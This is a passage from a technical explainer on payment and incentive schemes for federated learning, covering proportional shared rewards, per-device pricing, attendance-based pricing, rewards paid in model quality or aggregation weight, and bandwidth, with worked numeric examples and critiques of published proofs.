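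Take ω = 0.8 and c = 0.1. With a single device, the second derivative is negative only from round 5 onwards. With ten such devices it is negative only from round 41. Setting the slope to zero gives γ = Σω/(2t − Σ(ω/c)), which for the ten devices is 8/(2t − 80):

| Round t | γ where the slope is zero | Best γ between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 1 |
| 40 | none | 1 |
| 42 | 2 | 1 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
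| 100 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

An equilibrium exists in every round, because the utility is continuous and the allowed range, from 0 to 1, is closed and bounded. However, the formula for it is wrong for the first 43 rounds. In round 42, for example, the formula gives a value outside that range even though the utility is concave. The server should keep γ at 1 until round 44 and lower it after that.

The participation proof also has a gap. It assumes that a device never loses because it can always choose zero epochs, but the preceding proof sets a minimum number of epochs, which might not be zero. With a minimum of one epoch, each of the ten devices would lose about 0.05 in round 100.

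If devices can train only for whole epochs, ties occur again. In round 60, the server's best γ would be 0.375, where every device is indifferent between one epoch and two. The server's utility is 2.06 if they all choose two epochs and −1.69 if they all choose one.

FLamma's test results don't depend on whether an equilibrium exists. In an experiment with unevenly divided CIFAR-10 photos, it reached 56.5% accuracy, against 40.4% for the best of four rival methods. But the clients trained for an assigned ten local iterations before the server scored them, so the experiment doesn't show how many iterations devices would choose for themselves.

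### Auditing an existence proof

1. Look at the server's condition and check that the devices' responses change with the price. If the same fixed response appears on both sides, try a price of zero. If zero wins, the definition is wrong, although the calculation that follows may still be right.
2. Work out each device's best response with staying out as an option, and note every price at which it is indifferent. Fixed costs, minimum standards and whole-number choices all create such prices.
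3. Check that the allowed prices include both endpoints and have an upper limit.
4. Substitute the responses into the server's utility, keep every sum, and take the second derivative. Write down which parameter values make it negative, and check them in the first round as well as the last.
5. Find where the slope is zero. If that is outside the allowed range, compare the endpoints.
6. Compute the server's profit at each indifference price and just to either side of it. If the best price is one of these, the proof needs a rule for ties, and the server needs a safety margin.
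7. Treat uniqueness as a separate claim. When one device's payment depends on what the others do, the devices may have several equilibria among themselves at the same price.
8. Pick numbers for three or four devices, calculate the server's profit at a few hundred prices, and compare the highest with the paper's formula.

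## Sharing a fixed reward among devices

When a server posts a price per unit, its total payment isn't known until the updates arrive. It can instead announce a total reward, R, and divide it among the devices in proportion to what they contribute. A device that supplies x units out of a total of X receives R × x/X, so its pay depends on how much the others supply.

Payment schemes for federated learning took this rule from work on phone sensing, in which a company pays people to collect readings such as traffic or noise levels with their phones. In *Crowdsourcing to Smartphones*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2012) solved the game for a platform that divides R among phones according to the time each spends sensing. Hu and Gong later replaced time with privacy budgets. Economists had long used the same formula to model lobbying, where rivals spend money to win a larger share of a fixed prize.

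### The devices' equilibrium

In the phone-sensing model every unit costs a device the same amount, so the cost is c times x, not c times x squared as in the earlier examples. A device's profit is

R × x/X − cx

If the device supplies a little more, its share rises, but so does the total, which lowers what every unit earns, including its own. The net gain from one more unit is R(X − x)/X². The device stops where this equals its unit cost c, which gives

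x = X(1 − cX/R)

Adding this up over all N devices that take part gives the total:

X = (N − 1)R / (sum of the unit costs)

Suppose R = 10, and devices D, E and F have unit costs of 1, 1 and 1.5 and no upload costs. Together they contribute 2 × 10/3.5 ≈ 5.71 units.

| Device | Unit cost | Contribution | Payment | Computing cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 2.45 | 4.29 | 2.45 | 1.84 |
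| E | 1 | 2.45 | 4.29 | 2.45 | 1.84 |
| F | 1.5 | 0.82 | 1.43 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| Total | | 5.71 | 10 | 6.12 | 3.88 |

This is a Nash equilibrium. D's profit would fall to 1.80 if D cut its contribution to 2 units, and to 1.79 if D raised it to 3.

The server pays 10/5.71 = 1.75 per unit. This price is the sum of the unit costs divided by N − 1, so it doesn't depend on R. If the server doubles the reward to 20, every device doubles its contribution and the server still pays 1.75 per unit.

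A device takes part only if its unit cost is below this implied price. Yang and colleagues find the participants by sorting the devices by unit cost, starting with the two lowest, and adding the next device as long as its cost is below the implied price with that device included. With D and E already in, F joins if its unit cost is below 2. Otherwise F stays out however large the reward, because D and E respond to a larger reward by training more. If the server instead paid a price per unit, it could always bring F in by raising that price.

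The rule therefore concentrates the work on the devices with the lowest unit costs. Yang and colleagues found in simulation that fewer phones took part as costs became more varied. If 1,000 phones have unit costs spread evenly from 1 to 5, their procedure selects only the 23 with the lowest costs. In federated learning, the model would then be trained on data from those 23 phones, and a bigger reward wouldn't add any others.

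The server also needs at least two participants, because a lone device collects the whole of R for any positive contribution and so would always gain by halving what it supplies.

### The server's choice of R

Since the same devices take part at any reward, the total rises linearly with R. In the example, every 1.75 added to the reward buys one more unit. If each unit were worth 10 to the server, it would gain by raising R until the devices ran out of capacity. A best reward exists only if extra training becomes less valuable as the total grows.

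Suppose X units are worth 11.75 × ln(1 + X) to the server. The server should raise R until one more unit is worth only the implied price of 1.75, which happens at 5.71 units and a reward of 10. Its profit is then 12.4, compared with 10.9 at R = 5 and 11.5 at R = 15. For any value of the form θ ln(1 + X), the best reward is θ minus the implied price.

Yang and colleagues use a curve with two logarithms, one for the diminishing value of a single phone's time and one for that of extra phones. They prove that the server's profit is strictly concave in R, so exactly one reward is best, and a computer can find it by repeatedly narrowing the range. The jumps in profit that complicated the unit price don't occur here, because no device enters or leaves as R changes. They found the equilibrium for 1,000 phones in less than half a millisecond.

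In simulations in the longer version, *Incentive Mechanisms for Crowdsensing* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2015), the best reward rose with the number of phones and then levelled off, and it fell as costs became more varied. The researchers assume that the server knows which unit costs occur and how common each is, and they expect it to learn this from past data. They warn that the results don't extend straightforwardly to nonlinear costs, such as the squared costs of devices A, B and C.

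### Several equilibria at the same reward

The proof that there is only one equilibrium also depends on devices having no fixed costs. Suppose three identical devices each have a unit cost of 1 and an upload cost of 1.5, and R is again 10.

If all three take part, each supplies 2.22 units and receives 3.33. This leaves 1.11 after computing costs, which doesn't cover the upload, so each loses 0.39. If only two take part, each supplies 2.5 units, receives 5 and makes a profit of 1. If the third device then joined, its best contribution would be √(RY/c) − Y = 2.07 units, where Y = 5 is what the other two supply. It would earn 0.86 before the upload cost and end up 0.64 worse off than if it had stayed out.

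So any two devices can take part while the third stays out, which makes three equilibria. The number of equilibria depends on the upload cost:

| Upload cost | Who takes part in equilibrium | Total training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.86 | All three | 6.67 |
| 0.86 to 1.11 | All three, or any two | 6.67 or 5 |
| 1.11 to 2.5 | Any two | 5 |
| 2.5 to 10 | No equilibrium in which each device makes a definite choice | None |

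The game doesn't determine which pair will train. If the devices have different data, different pairs produce different trained models for the same payment. The devices may also fail to coordinate. If all three train 2.5 units, each expecting to be one of the pair, each loses 0.67. If each expects the other two to train, none of them will.

With upload costs, the number of participants depends on R, so a larger reward helps bring in more devices. At an upload cost of 1.5, all three devices can take part once R reaches 13.5, but outcomes with only two participants remain possible until R is about 17.5. The server can spend less by choosing the participants itself and telling them how many others it has invited.

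### Deadlines and unreliable uploads

Jiang and Wu (2021), in *A Reward Response Game in the Blockchain-powered Federated Learning System*, add a deadline to the shared reward. Each device chooses how many seconds to train, and earns nothing unless it finishes both training and uploading by the deadline. Its contribution is the number of examples it processes, so its unit cost is its cost per second divided by its speed. If the deadline doesn't limit any device's training time, the equilibrium is the one above.

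In one simulation, five identical devices each needed 10 seconds to upload and had a deadline of 100 seconds, which left at most 90 seconds for training. Each device trained for 32 seconds at a reward of R = 200, 64 seconds at R = 400, and the full 90 seconds at both R = 600 and R = 1,000. By the formula, the devices reach the limit at a reward of about 563, so a server that offers more pays extra for no additional training.

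Jiang and Wu also tried dividing the reward among devices according to the estimated accuracy of each device's own model. Accuracy rises more slowly as data increases, so later training earns less and the devices stopped sooner. With a deadline of 160 seconds and R = 1,000, the devices trained for 150 seconds when paid by data. When paid by accuracy, they trained for 144 or 117 seconds, depending on which of two datasets the accuracy curve came from. Paying by data therefore gave the server more training for the same reward, but required more effort from the devices.

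Their proof that the equilibrium is unique relies on a condition that can't hold for every device at once when there are two or more. The 2012 proof doesn't use that condition and covers the case without a deadline.

Upload times vary in practice, so Jiang and Wu next model them with a normal distribution (a bell curve). A device that trains longer leaves less time for its upload and is more likely to miss the deadline. They report that uncertainty in upload times makes devices train longer. With a deadline of 140 seconds, uploads averaging 15 seconds and R = 100, training time rose from 16 to 27 seconds when the standard deviation of the upload time rose from 0 to 10 seconds.

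That result doesn't follow from their model. A device that trains for 16 seconds has 124 seconds left for an upload that takes about 15, so it almost never misses the deadline, and 16 seconds should still be its best choice. Uncertainty matters only when a device trains until close to the deadline, and it should then make the device stop sooner. At R = 800, a device with a steady connection trains for 125 seconds. Solving the model with a standard deviation of 10 gives about 100 seconds, but the reported figure is 128, which leaves 12 seconds for an upload that takes 15 on average.

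### How much surplus the rule wastes

Jiang and Wu also calculate a price of anarchy, but they divide the selfish total by the best total, the reverse of the ratio used earlier for A, B and C. A value of 1 therefore means no waste, and lower values mean more waste. They prove a lower bound of 0.5, which would mean the game always achieves at least half of the possible surplus.

The proof relies on a general theorem about games with diminishing returns. One of its conditions is that each player earns at least as much as it adds to the total surplus, and the shared reward breaks this condition just when the server sets R to suit itself. The server raises R until the last unit is worth exactly the implied price. Earlier units are worth more than that, so every device adds more than it receives. (The proof also prints another of its inequalities the wrong way round.)

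A small example shows that the bound can fail. Two devices each have a unit cost of 1 and no upload cost, and X units are worth 2.5 × ln(1 + X) to the server. The largest possible surplus is 0.79, when the devices supply 1.5 units in total. With two devices, the implied price is 2, twice the unit cost, so the server offers a reward of 0.5 and buys 0.25 units. The surplus is then 0.31, and its ratio to the largest possible surplus is 0.39.

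With four such devices, the implied price falls to 1.33 and the ratio rises to 0.88. More competition pushes the price closer to the cost, so the server buys nearly the right amount. This may be why the ratio always stayed above one half in Jiang and Wu's simulations, which used 4 to 128 identical devices. The bound is a reasonable guide for large groups of similar devices, but it isn't a guarantee.

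### Two recent schemes

*A Service-Oriented Adaptive Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (September 2025) divides a reward at two levels. A publisher who wants a model announces a total budget, which the organisations that train models split in proportion to the data they bring. Each organisation recruits workers to collect its data and divides its share of the budget among them, again in proportion to the data.

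The upper level is the 2012 game with data in place of time, and it has the same equilibrium. The publisher's best budget follows the rule above, θ minus the implied price, adjusted for how quickly accuracy rises with data. The lower level has no formula for its solution because the workers also get tired and receive a bonus for taking part. The researchers simulated the workers' behavior using reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn by trial and error.

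The unit cost of data has to be the same at both levels. The publisher starts with a guess at each organisation's unit cost and works out how much data each should supply. A search then finds the budget that gets the simulated workers to collect that amount. This gives a new unit cost, and the calculation repeats. In one test the unit costs settled after about ten repetitions, and one organisation dropped out after the first because its costs were too high.

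In one test, the scheme gave the publisher a higher utility and more data than a fixed data price of 10 or random prices between 0 and 10. The fixed price of 10 is a weak baseline, because in another test the organisations' data cost only 0.2 per unit at the start. A fair comparison would use the best fixed price.

The scheme also doesn't account for the fixed costs that produce several equilibria. Each organisation pays a fixed cost of 4 for communication and computing, but this cost drops out of the equilibrium formula, and the procedure doesn't check whether the organisation can cover it. Four identical organisations each keep a sixteenth of the budget after paying for data, so all four lose money if the budget is below 64.

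*FEDBUD*, from April 2026, describes a scheme that pays edge nodes for data and privacy together. In each round, a node chooses how many examples to use, B, and a privacy budget, ε. Its share of the reward is log(B × ε) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all nodes. Its costs rise with the squares of B and ε, and it has limits on the total computing it will do and the total privacy it will give up over the training run.

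A node can't see the other nodes' choices, so it can't work out its share. *FEDBUD* replaces the sum over all nodes with an estimate and adjusts it until it matches the choices it leads to. For each node, the shared reward then becomes a price again, with each unit of log(B × ε) earning the reward divided by the estimate. This ignores the node's own effect on the sum, which is reasonable with 100 nodes.

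In a test on CIFAR-10 photos with 100 nodes and 100 rounds, the reward settled at about 76,300 per round after 50 to 60 rounds, and a node's choices settled at about 40 examples and a privacy budget of 20.7. Because of the logarithm, pay responds weakly to effort, and doubling the data would raise the node's pay by only about 10%. An equal share of the reward is 763 per node, while the node's costs at those choices, with average unit costs, are about 61, so most of the pay rewards the node for taking part.

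When the server put less weight on money, its total payments rose from 38 million to 399 million, but the gap between the model's loss and the best possible loss shrank by only 1.3%. Payments grew almost in inverse proportion to that weight. The formulas predict this pattern when nodes have reached their limits and can't supply more, so the server probably kept raising a reward that could no longer have much effect.

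Under *FEDBUD*, the server had lower costs than with constant or random rewards, and nodes had higher utility than with constant or random choices. Neither comparison shows whether a simple unit price would have done as well. The model also leaves out upload costs.

### A known bill or a known amount of work

With a shared reward, the server's total payment is fixed but the amount of training is uncertain. If the server instead pays a fixed price per unit of training, each device can decide how much to train without guessing what the others will do, but the total payment depends on which devices take part.

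Devices A and B, with their original squared costs and upload costs, show the difference. At a price of 5 the server bought 3.75 units from them for 18.75. Suppose it had offered 18.75 as a shared reward instead:

| Who turns up | Price of 5 per unit | Shared reward of 18.75 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, as expected | 3.75 units for 18.75 | 2.57 units for 18.75 |
| A, B and another phone like each of them | 7.5 units for 37.5 | 4.53 units for 18.75, or 3.90 if one of the phones like B stays out |
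| Only A | 2.5 units for 12.5 | Almost nothing for 18.75 |

The server pays the same total reward however many phones join, so it gets more training for its money when more join than expected and less when fewer do. It could limit the loss from low participation by paying the full reward only if the phones' total contribution reaches a set minimum.

Even when A and B take part as expected, the shared reward buys 31% less training than a price per unit does for the same money. A supplies 59% of the total, so most of what it earns from an extra unit comes out of the payment for its earlier units, and it gains only 41% of the average payment per unit. If a unit is worth 10 to the server, the server can make a profit of at most 8.84 here with a shared reward, less than half of the 18.75 it makes with a price of 5. With thousands of phones, each phone's share is tiny, so an extra unit earns almost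 the full average payment.

Devices can also exploit a fixed total reward by agreeing to train less. If D, E and F all trained a tenth as much, they would still share 10, and their computing costs would fall from 6.12 to 0.61. Each would gain by breaking the agreement, but one owner with several phones, or a few hospitals that know each other, might keep to it. Under a unit price, their pay would also fall to a tenth.

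A known total also makes the server's promise easier to enforce. In Jiang and Wu's system, the server deposits R in a smart contract before training begins. The contract rejects late models, scores the others on a test dataset and pays out the deposit according to the scores. A server that pays by the unit would have to deposit enough for the largest possible bill, or set a cap and turn devices away once it reached it.

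## One price for all or a price for each device

Under a single price, the server pays every device the same amount per unit of training. If the server knows its devices' costs, it can earn more by setting a separate price for each one.

### Personal prices for A, B and C

At v = 10, the best single price was 5, which earned the server 18.75. It left out C, whose lowest acceptable price is 8. With personal prices, the server can offer 8 to C and still pay 5 to A and B. It buys one unit from C, gains 2 on it, and earns 20.75 in total.

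Device C has the highest costs and gets the highest price per unit, but it makes no profit because its price of 8 only just covers computing and upload. Devices A and B get the same price, although B's computing cost is twice A's. When computing costs are quadratic, the server's best price is v/2 whatever the cost coefficient, so the server pays more only to a device that would refuse v/2.

The gain depends on v:

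| Server's value v | Best single price | Profit | Personal prices for A, B and C | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.125 | 2.5, 4, no offer | 4.125 |
| 7 | 4 | 9 | 3.5, 4, no offer | 9.125 |
| 10 | 5 | 18.75 | 5, 5, 8 | 20.75 |
| 12 | 8 | 28 | 6, 6, 8 | 31 |
| 16 | 8 | 56 | 8, 8, 8 | 56 |

At v = 10, no device is worse off with personal prices. At v = 12, the best single price is already 8, and personal prices let the server cut A's and B's prices to 6. The server gains 3, but A's profit falls from 15 to 8 and B's from 6 to 2.5. Total surplus drops from 49 to 41.5 because A and B train less.

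A server that knows the costs exactly could go further and offer each device a fixed payment for a fixed number of units instead of a unit price. At v = 10, it could offer A 26 for 5 units, B 14.5 for 2.5 units and C 10.25 for 1.25 units. Each payment just covers the device's costs, so the server would keep all of the maximum surplus, 36.75.

All of this depends on the server knowing what each device will accept. The server can't simply ask the devices for their costs, because A could report C's costs, receive a price of 8, and earn 15 instead of 5.25.

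With a price for each device, owners also have to accept unequal pay. A gets 5 and C gets 8 for the same unit of training, so A's owner may feel penalized for having a better phone. A single price can seem unfair too, because it can favor devices with less data, as in the deadline game of Zhang and colleagues.

### What a model loses when only cheap devices train

So far we have treated a unit of training from C as worth the same as a unit from A, which is true only if their data are alike. If C's data are different, leaving C out changes what the model learns.

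Suppose the model is a single number, and each device's loss is the squared distance between the model and the number that fits its own data best. That number is 1 for A, 2 for B and 6 for C, and all three have the same amount of data. The model with the lowest average loss is 3, the mean of the three numbers, and its average loss is 4.7. If the server hires only A and B, the model converges to 1.5. The average loss is then 6.9, and C's own loss rises from 9 to 20.25. More rounds don't help, because they only bring the model closer to 1.5.

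Luo and colleagues object to training only on a fixed group of devices because the group is rarely a random sample. If old phones and weak signals are more common among poorer or rural owners, a server that picks the cheapest devices will build a model that works worse for those people.

### Paying for attendance

Luo and colleagues instead propose paying each device according to the probability q that it joins a round. Each device has its own price P, so it earns Pq and bears a cost of cq², which covers computing, communication and the other uses its owner gives up.

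Suppose A joins every round, B half of them and C a quarter. If the server simply added each participant's change with its usual weight, the one-number model would settle on 2 instead of 3. To correct this, the server divides each device's weight by its probability of joining:

new model = old model + Σ (a/q) × (device's model − old model)

The sum covers the devices that joined the round, and a is the device's share of all the data. If the old model is 0 and each device trains until it fits its own data, the average change is

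1 × (1/3) × 1 + 0.5 × (2/3) × 2 + 0.25 × (4/3) × 6 = 3

which is the change that full participation would have produced.

The result of a single round can be far from this average. If only A participates, the model moves to 0.33, and if all three devices do, it moves to 9.7. The server applies the weights to the changes rather than to the models because the weights rarely add up to 1. When all three devices participate, the weights add up to 7/3, so a weighted sum of the models would more than double every parameter. Luo and colleagues shrink the training steps over time, which reduces the swings, but infrequent participation still makes training less steady and therefore slower.

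### Predicting what attendance is worth

To set prices, the server needs to know how much each device's attendance will improve the model, and it can't find out by training the model first. Luo and colleagues use a convergence bound, a formula that limits how far the model's loss can be from the lowest possible loss after R rounds:

expected loss − lowest loss ≤ (1/R) × (α Σ (1 − q)a²G²/q + β)

The sum covers all devices, including those that rarely join. G is an upper limit on the size of the corrections computed from a device's data during training, so it tends to be large when the model fits the data badly. α depends on the learning task and the number of local steps. β covers everything that attendance doesn't affect, such as the quality of the starting model.

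The bound depends on how often a device joins, q, through the term (1 − q)/q, which is 0 for a device that always joins, 1 for a device that joins half the time, 9 at 10% and 99 at 1%. Raising a device's attendance from 10% to 20% lowers this term by 5, while raising it from 80% to 90% lowers it by only 0.14. The bound grows without limit as q approaches zero, so every device has to attend sometimes.

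The bound holds only for simple models such as logistic regression, and the actual loss may be much lower. Luo and colleagues use it because it shows roughly how the loss changes with device participation. The server can estimate G from the sizes of the corrections that devices report, so it needs some training before it can set accurate prices.

### Why costlier devices get higher prices

Let d = αa²G²/R, which measures how much a device's attendance matters to the bound. At price P, an owner with no interest in the model chooses attendance q = P/(2c), as long as that is below 1. The server must therefore pay that device Pq = 2cq² per round for attendance q.

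The server wants the lowest bound its budget can buy. A little more attendance from a device lowers the bound at a rate of d/q² and costs the server 4cq. At the best prices, the last bit of money has the same effect on every device, so d/(4cq³) is equal for all of them. Calling that common value 1/K gives

q = ∛(Kd/(4c)) and P = 2cq = ∛(2Kc²d)

K is what the server pays, at the margin, to lower the bound by one unit. It is the same for every device and rises with the budget.

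A device with eight times the cost of another but equally important data therefore gets four times the price, participates half as often, and earns twice as much per round. A device with eight times as much data, at the same cost and G, gets four times the price and participates four times as often, unless it reaches its maximum participation rate.

Take A, B and C with their computing costs of 1, 2 and 4 as the attendance costs, no upload costs, d = 1 for each and a budget of 3 per round:

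| | Single price | Attendance | Personal price | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.85 | 93% | 1.25 | 62% |
| B | 1.85 | 46% | 1.98 | 50% |
| C | 1.85 | 23% | 3.15 | 39% |
| Part of the bound due to missed rounds | | 4.56 | | 3.16 |

Under the single price, A joins almost every round, though one more round from A hardly helps, and C joins few. Personal prices shift money from A to C and cut the part of the bound due to missed rounds by 31%. C also earns the highest profit, 0.62 compared with 0.39 for A.

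In the earlier example, the server was paying for interchangeable units, and C got a higher price because it would not have trained otherwise. Here C would take part at any positive price, and the server pays it more because no other device can supply C's data.

### Why some owners would pay the server

Some owners want the finished model for themselves, for instance because they have too little data to train a good one. Luo and colleagues give such an owner an extra benefit of h for each unit by which training lowers the model's loss. (They assume that the server knows h and c for everyone.) The owner's best attendance then satisfies

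P + hd/q² = 2cq

so the owner will join even at a price of zero. The server's best price becomes

P = ∛(2c²d) × (K − 3h) / (K − h)^(2/3)

The price is negative, meaning that the owner pays to take part, once h is more than a third of K. Compared with an otherwise identical owner who doesn't care about the model:

| Owner's interest h, as a share of K | Price | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
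| 10% | 75% | 97% |
| 20% | 46% | 93% |
| 33% | 0 | 87% |
| 50% | −79% | 79% |

Owners who are more interested in the model attend fewer rounds. They would attend more at any given price, but the server cuts their price enough that they attend less. The server can also charge an owner more per round when the owner attends less, because in the formula each missed round then harms the model more. It spends the savings on owners who need to be paid to attend.

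When a device's owner has a stake in the model, the server's budget constraint becomes harder to work with. Luo and colleagues therefore fix the devices' total cost, find the best participation levels for that total, and repeat this for a range of totals.

The negative prices depend on a weakness in the pricing model. Because the bound grows without limit as q approaches zero, each owner acts as if its absence would ruin the trained model. In the one-number example, leaving C out only raised the average loss from 4.7 to 6.9. The pricing model also assumes that owners receive the trained model whether or not they take part. One phone owner among thousands would therefore have little reason to pay for the chance to train, though a hospital with patients unlike anyone else's might if there were only a few hospitals.

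Charging for the model itself is more plausible. In *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (2026), each owner can stay out, join the training and get the model, or buy the finished model. The platform sets the price of the model and a reward for joining, which can be negative for owners who contribute little. Suppose the model is worth 10 to an owner, who could buy it for 6 or help train it at a cost of 3. Buying leaves a gain of 4 and training leaves a gain of 7, so the owner would rather train as long as the platform charges less than 3 for joining.

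Participants can also pay each other, with the server only passing the money on. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) proposes a scheme that charges some participants and pays others in each round, depending on the updates they send. The payments add up to zero.

*Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) compares two schemes of this kind. One sets a personal price for each participant's use of each other participant's data. Each participant gets back the cost of its own data and pays for all the useful data in the pool, at a rate equal to the value it would get from one more example. This maximizes total welfare and, if nobody's data harm anyone else's model, leaves every participant at least as well off as training alone. The other scheme gives each participant its Shapley value, which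 is fair by construction. But it rewards participants for what they would have added to small groups, where data are scarce and valuable, so they tend to contribute too much.

The efficient scheme can be unfair to the most useful participant. In one example with three participants, the one whose data helped the others most received 80% of its Shapley value, while the one that gained most from the others' data received 139%. Both schemes pay identical participants the same amount, so a server has to choose between efficiency and fairness only when participants' data or costs differ, which is also when it might want to set personal prices.

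### The test on forty small computers

Luo and colleagues tested their prices on 40 Raspberry Pis connected by Wi-Fi to a laptop acting as the server. They used three datasets: 22,377 synthetic examples, 14,463 handwritten digits from MNIST, and 35,155 handwritten lower-case letters from EMNIST. A few devices held most of the data, and each device in the MNIST test had between one and six of the ten digits. They trained a logistic regression model for up to 1,000 rounds, with 100 local steps per round, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

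They compared their personal prices with a uniform price and with prices proportional to each device's amount of data, all on the same budget. These are the times to reach a target accuracy:

| Dataset | Personal prices | Prices by amount of data | Uniform price | Time saved against uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 668 s | 759 s | 871 s | 23% |
| MNIST digits | 411 s | 1,096 s | 1,767 s | 77% |
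| EMNIST letters | 1,412 s | 1,766 s | 2,645 s | 47% |

The paper's headline figure for MNIST is a 69% time saving, but the measured times give 77%. The results section gives 46.5%, which matches the letters dataset instead. The 69% may be a mix-up, since it is also the accuracy that the MNIST runs had to reach. Whichever figure is right, training was fastest with personal prices on all three datasets.

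Setting prices by each device's amount of data always made training faster than a uniform price did, but not as fast as individual prices for each device. Prices based only on the amount of data don't account for what a device costs to run or how unusual its data are.

The paper also reports that the owners' combined utility was higher than under a uniform price by 10,839 on the synthetic data, 77,975 on MNIST and 86,200 on EMNIST. The server's budgets were 200, 40 and 500, so nearly all of these gains must come from the value the paper assumes owners place on a better model. As the average assumed value on the synthetic data rose from 0 to 4,000 and then to 80,000, the number of devices paying the server rose from none to three and then to five.

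The Raspberry Pis did real training, but they didn't choose how often to take part. The researchers assigned each device a random cost and interest in the model, calculated its best attendance from the formulas, and ran the training at those rates. The test supports the method of choosing whom to pay more, which is the hardest part to get right from theory alone, but it did not measure how owners would respond to the offers.

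Unbiased training also makes the average less steady, because devices that rarely take part get a large weight when they do. *JSAM* (2026), a scheme for devices that add privacy noise to their updates, selects devices for their effect on performance, whereas several earlier schemes require unbiased selection.

### Paying with a better model

If owners want the model, the server can reward them with it, but only if it can withhold part of the model. Alkarmi and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan that almost nobody contributes data when everyone gets the finished model unconditionally. *Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2022) proposes giving better models to participants who contribute more data.

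Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution*, reward devices with both better models and money. The server works out how much data each device would collect if it trained alone. A device that contributes no more than that gets a model no better than its own. For each example beyond that amount, the server gives the device a more accurate model and a small payment. Once the device has earned the full model, further examples earn it only money.

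The server offers just enough extra accuracy to make each extra example worthwhile. Suppose a percentage point of accuracy is worth 10 to an owner, an example costs 0.05 to collect and process, and the server pays 0.01 for each extra one. The server must then offer accuracy worth slightly more than 0.04 for each extra example, which is just over 0.004 points. If the owner could reach 70% alone and the full model reaches 86%, the owner will contribute about 4,000 extra examples to gain the 16 points. These cost 200 and bring in 160 in accuracy and 40 in payments, so the owner is barely better off than alone. The server gets nearly all the benefit, in the form of more data.

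The server keeps a fixed share of what the model is worth to it and sets the payment per extra example by dividing the rest by the total number of examples. Devices learn this rate only when training ends, so they must decide how much to contribute without knowing it.

In tests with 16 devices on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the server's utility was up to five orders of magnitude higher than under an adapted version of the 2022 scheme, and devices contributed up to four orders of magnitude more data. Much of the difference comes from how accuracy is valued. The 2022 scheme values every percentage point equally. Bornstein and colleagues suggest valuing accuracy at 1/(1 − accuracy)² − 1, which rises by 0.15 when accuracy goes from 48% to 49% and by 7,500 when it goes from 98% to 99%.

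The scheme also has practical problems. The server must know each device's costs and how much its owner values accuracy. It must also deliberately make worse copies of the model, for example by adding noise. The shared model must be better than any model a device could train alone, which may not be true for a device with very unusual data.

Another problem is that the server sends the current model to every participant in each round, as is normal in federated averaging. An owner could keep a copy from one of the last rounds and ignore the worse version the server hands out at the end. Preventing this would require a way for devices to train a model they can't copy.

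### Paying with influence over the model

A server can also reward participants by adjusting each one's weight in the average. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this for small groups of institutions such as hospitals, which may refuse money or be unable to accept it. In its scheme, FedUCA, an institution takes part only if it expects the shared model to be more accurate than its local model on its own test data.

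The server tells each institution its weight in the average. The institution subtracts its own contribution from the shared model, mixes its newly trained model back in at different weights, and measures the accuracy of each mixture. Accuracy usually peaks at a weight between 0 and 1, because a weight of 0 ignores the institution's data and a weight of 1 ignores everyone else's. The institution fits a simple curve to these measurements and sends the server the curve's three coefficients and the lowest accuracy it will accept. The server then looks for weights that satisfy as many institutions as possible.

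In a test with ten participants and unevenly divided CIFAR-10 images, an average of 53% took part in each round, and the model reached 66.9% accuracy. With ordinary federated averaging and the same freedom to refuse, 11% took part and accuracy was 16.6%. With ordinary averaging, the first shared model combined very different local models and was worse than most of them, so participants rejected it. The next shared model had fewer updates and was even worse. Forcing everyone to take part for the first five rounds raised the accuracy of ordinary averaging to 47.7%.

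FedUCA's result depends partly on institutions overestimating the shared model, because each one judges it from a curve that is one round out of date and slightly too favorable. When institutions had to check the actual shared model instead, participation fell to 40% and accuracy to 58%, still well above ordinary averaging.

The server in FedUCA draws up five sets of weights, averages them in random proportions and uses the result. Because the accuracy curves bend downward, an institution does at least as well at its average weight as it would on average across the five sets, which gives the server a safety margin. The average is itself a single set of weights, so Yashwanth and colleagues are wrong to write that the mixture can satisfy participants when no single set could. The mixture still raised participation from 29% to 53% in practice, perhaps because of the margin or because the rules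 for mixing keep the weights closer to equal.

FedUCA gives up the unbiased average that Luo and colleagues' payments preserve. It shifts the model towards institutions that would otherwise leave, and some of the resulting error remains however long training lasts. It also relies on participants reporting their demands honestly. When every participant overstated its lowest acceptable accuracy by 5%, participation fell to 40%, and with a 10% overstatement it fell to 1.3%.

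Yashwanth and colleagues also estimate the monetary cost of the same participation. They assume ten participants who each require between 0.5 and 1.5 per round, and a server that pays everyone it hires the amount required by the cheapest participant it turns away. Over 100 rounds, hiring five costs about 523 and hiring nine about 1,268, because each additional participant raises the price for everyone. The server can't hire all ten, since it must turn someone away to set the price. If it knew each participant's requirement and paid exactly that, five would cost about 386, nine about 859 and all ten about 1,000.

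## Dividing bandwidth along with the price

The upload costs of A, B and C have been fixed so far. In practice they depend partly on how much of the radio channel each device may use, which the server or the network's operator can often decide. Giving a device more bandwidth lowers the price it will accept for the same training.

### What bandwidth does to an upload

The upload formula given earlier divides the size of the update by the transmission rate, B log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio), where B is the bandwidth. If the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same, doubling B halves both the upload time and the upload energy.

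Distance matters even more. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of their price-discrimination game, every device had 1 MHz of bandwidth and sent a 0.6-megabit update from 10 to 100 metres away. With their settings, a device transmitting at 0.1 watts finishes in 0.09 seconds from 10 metres and 4.4 seconds from 100 metres. At 0.02 watts, the lowest power in the simulation, the distant device needs 21 seconds, but the server paid nothing to devices that took more than 10 seconds. The update was also very small. The earlier image classifier's 6.7 MB update would take 8 seconds at 0.1 watts even from 10 metres.

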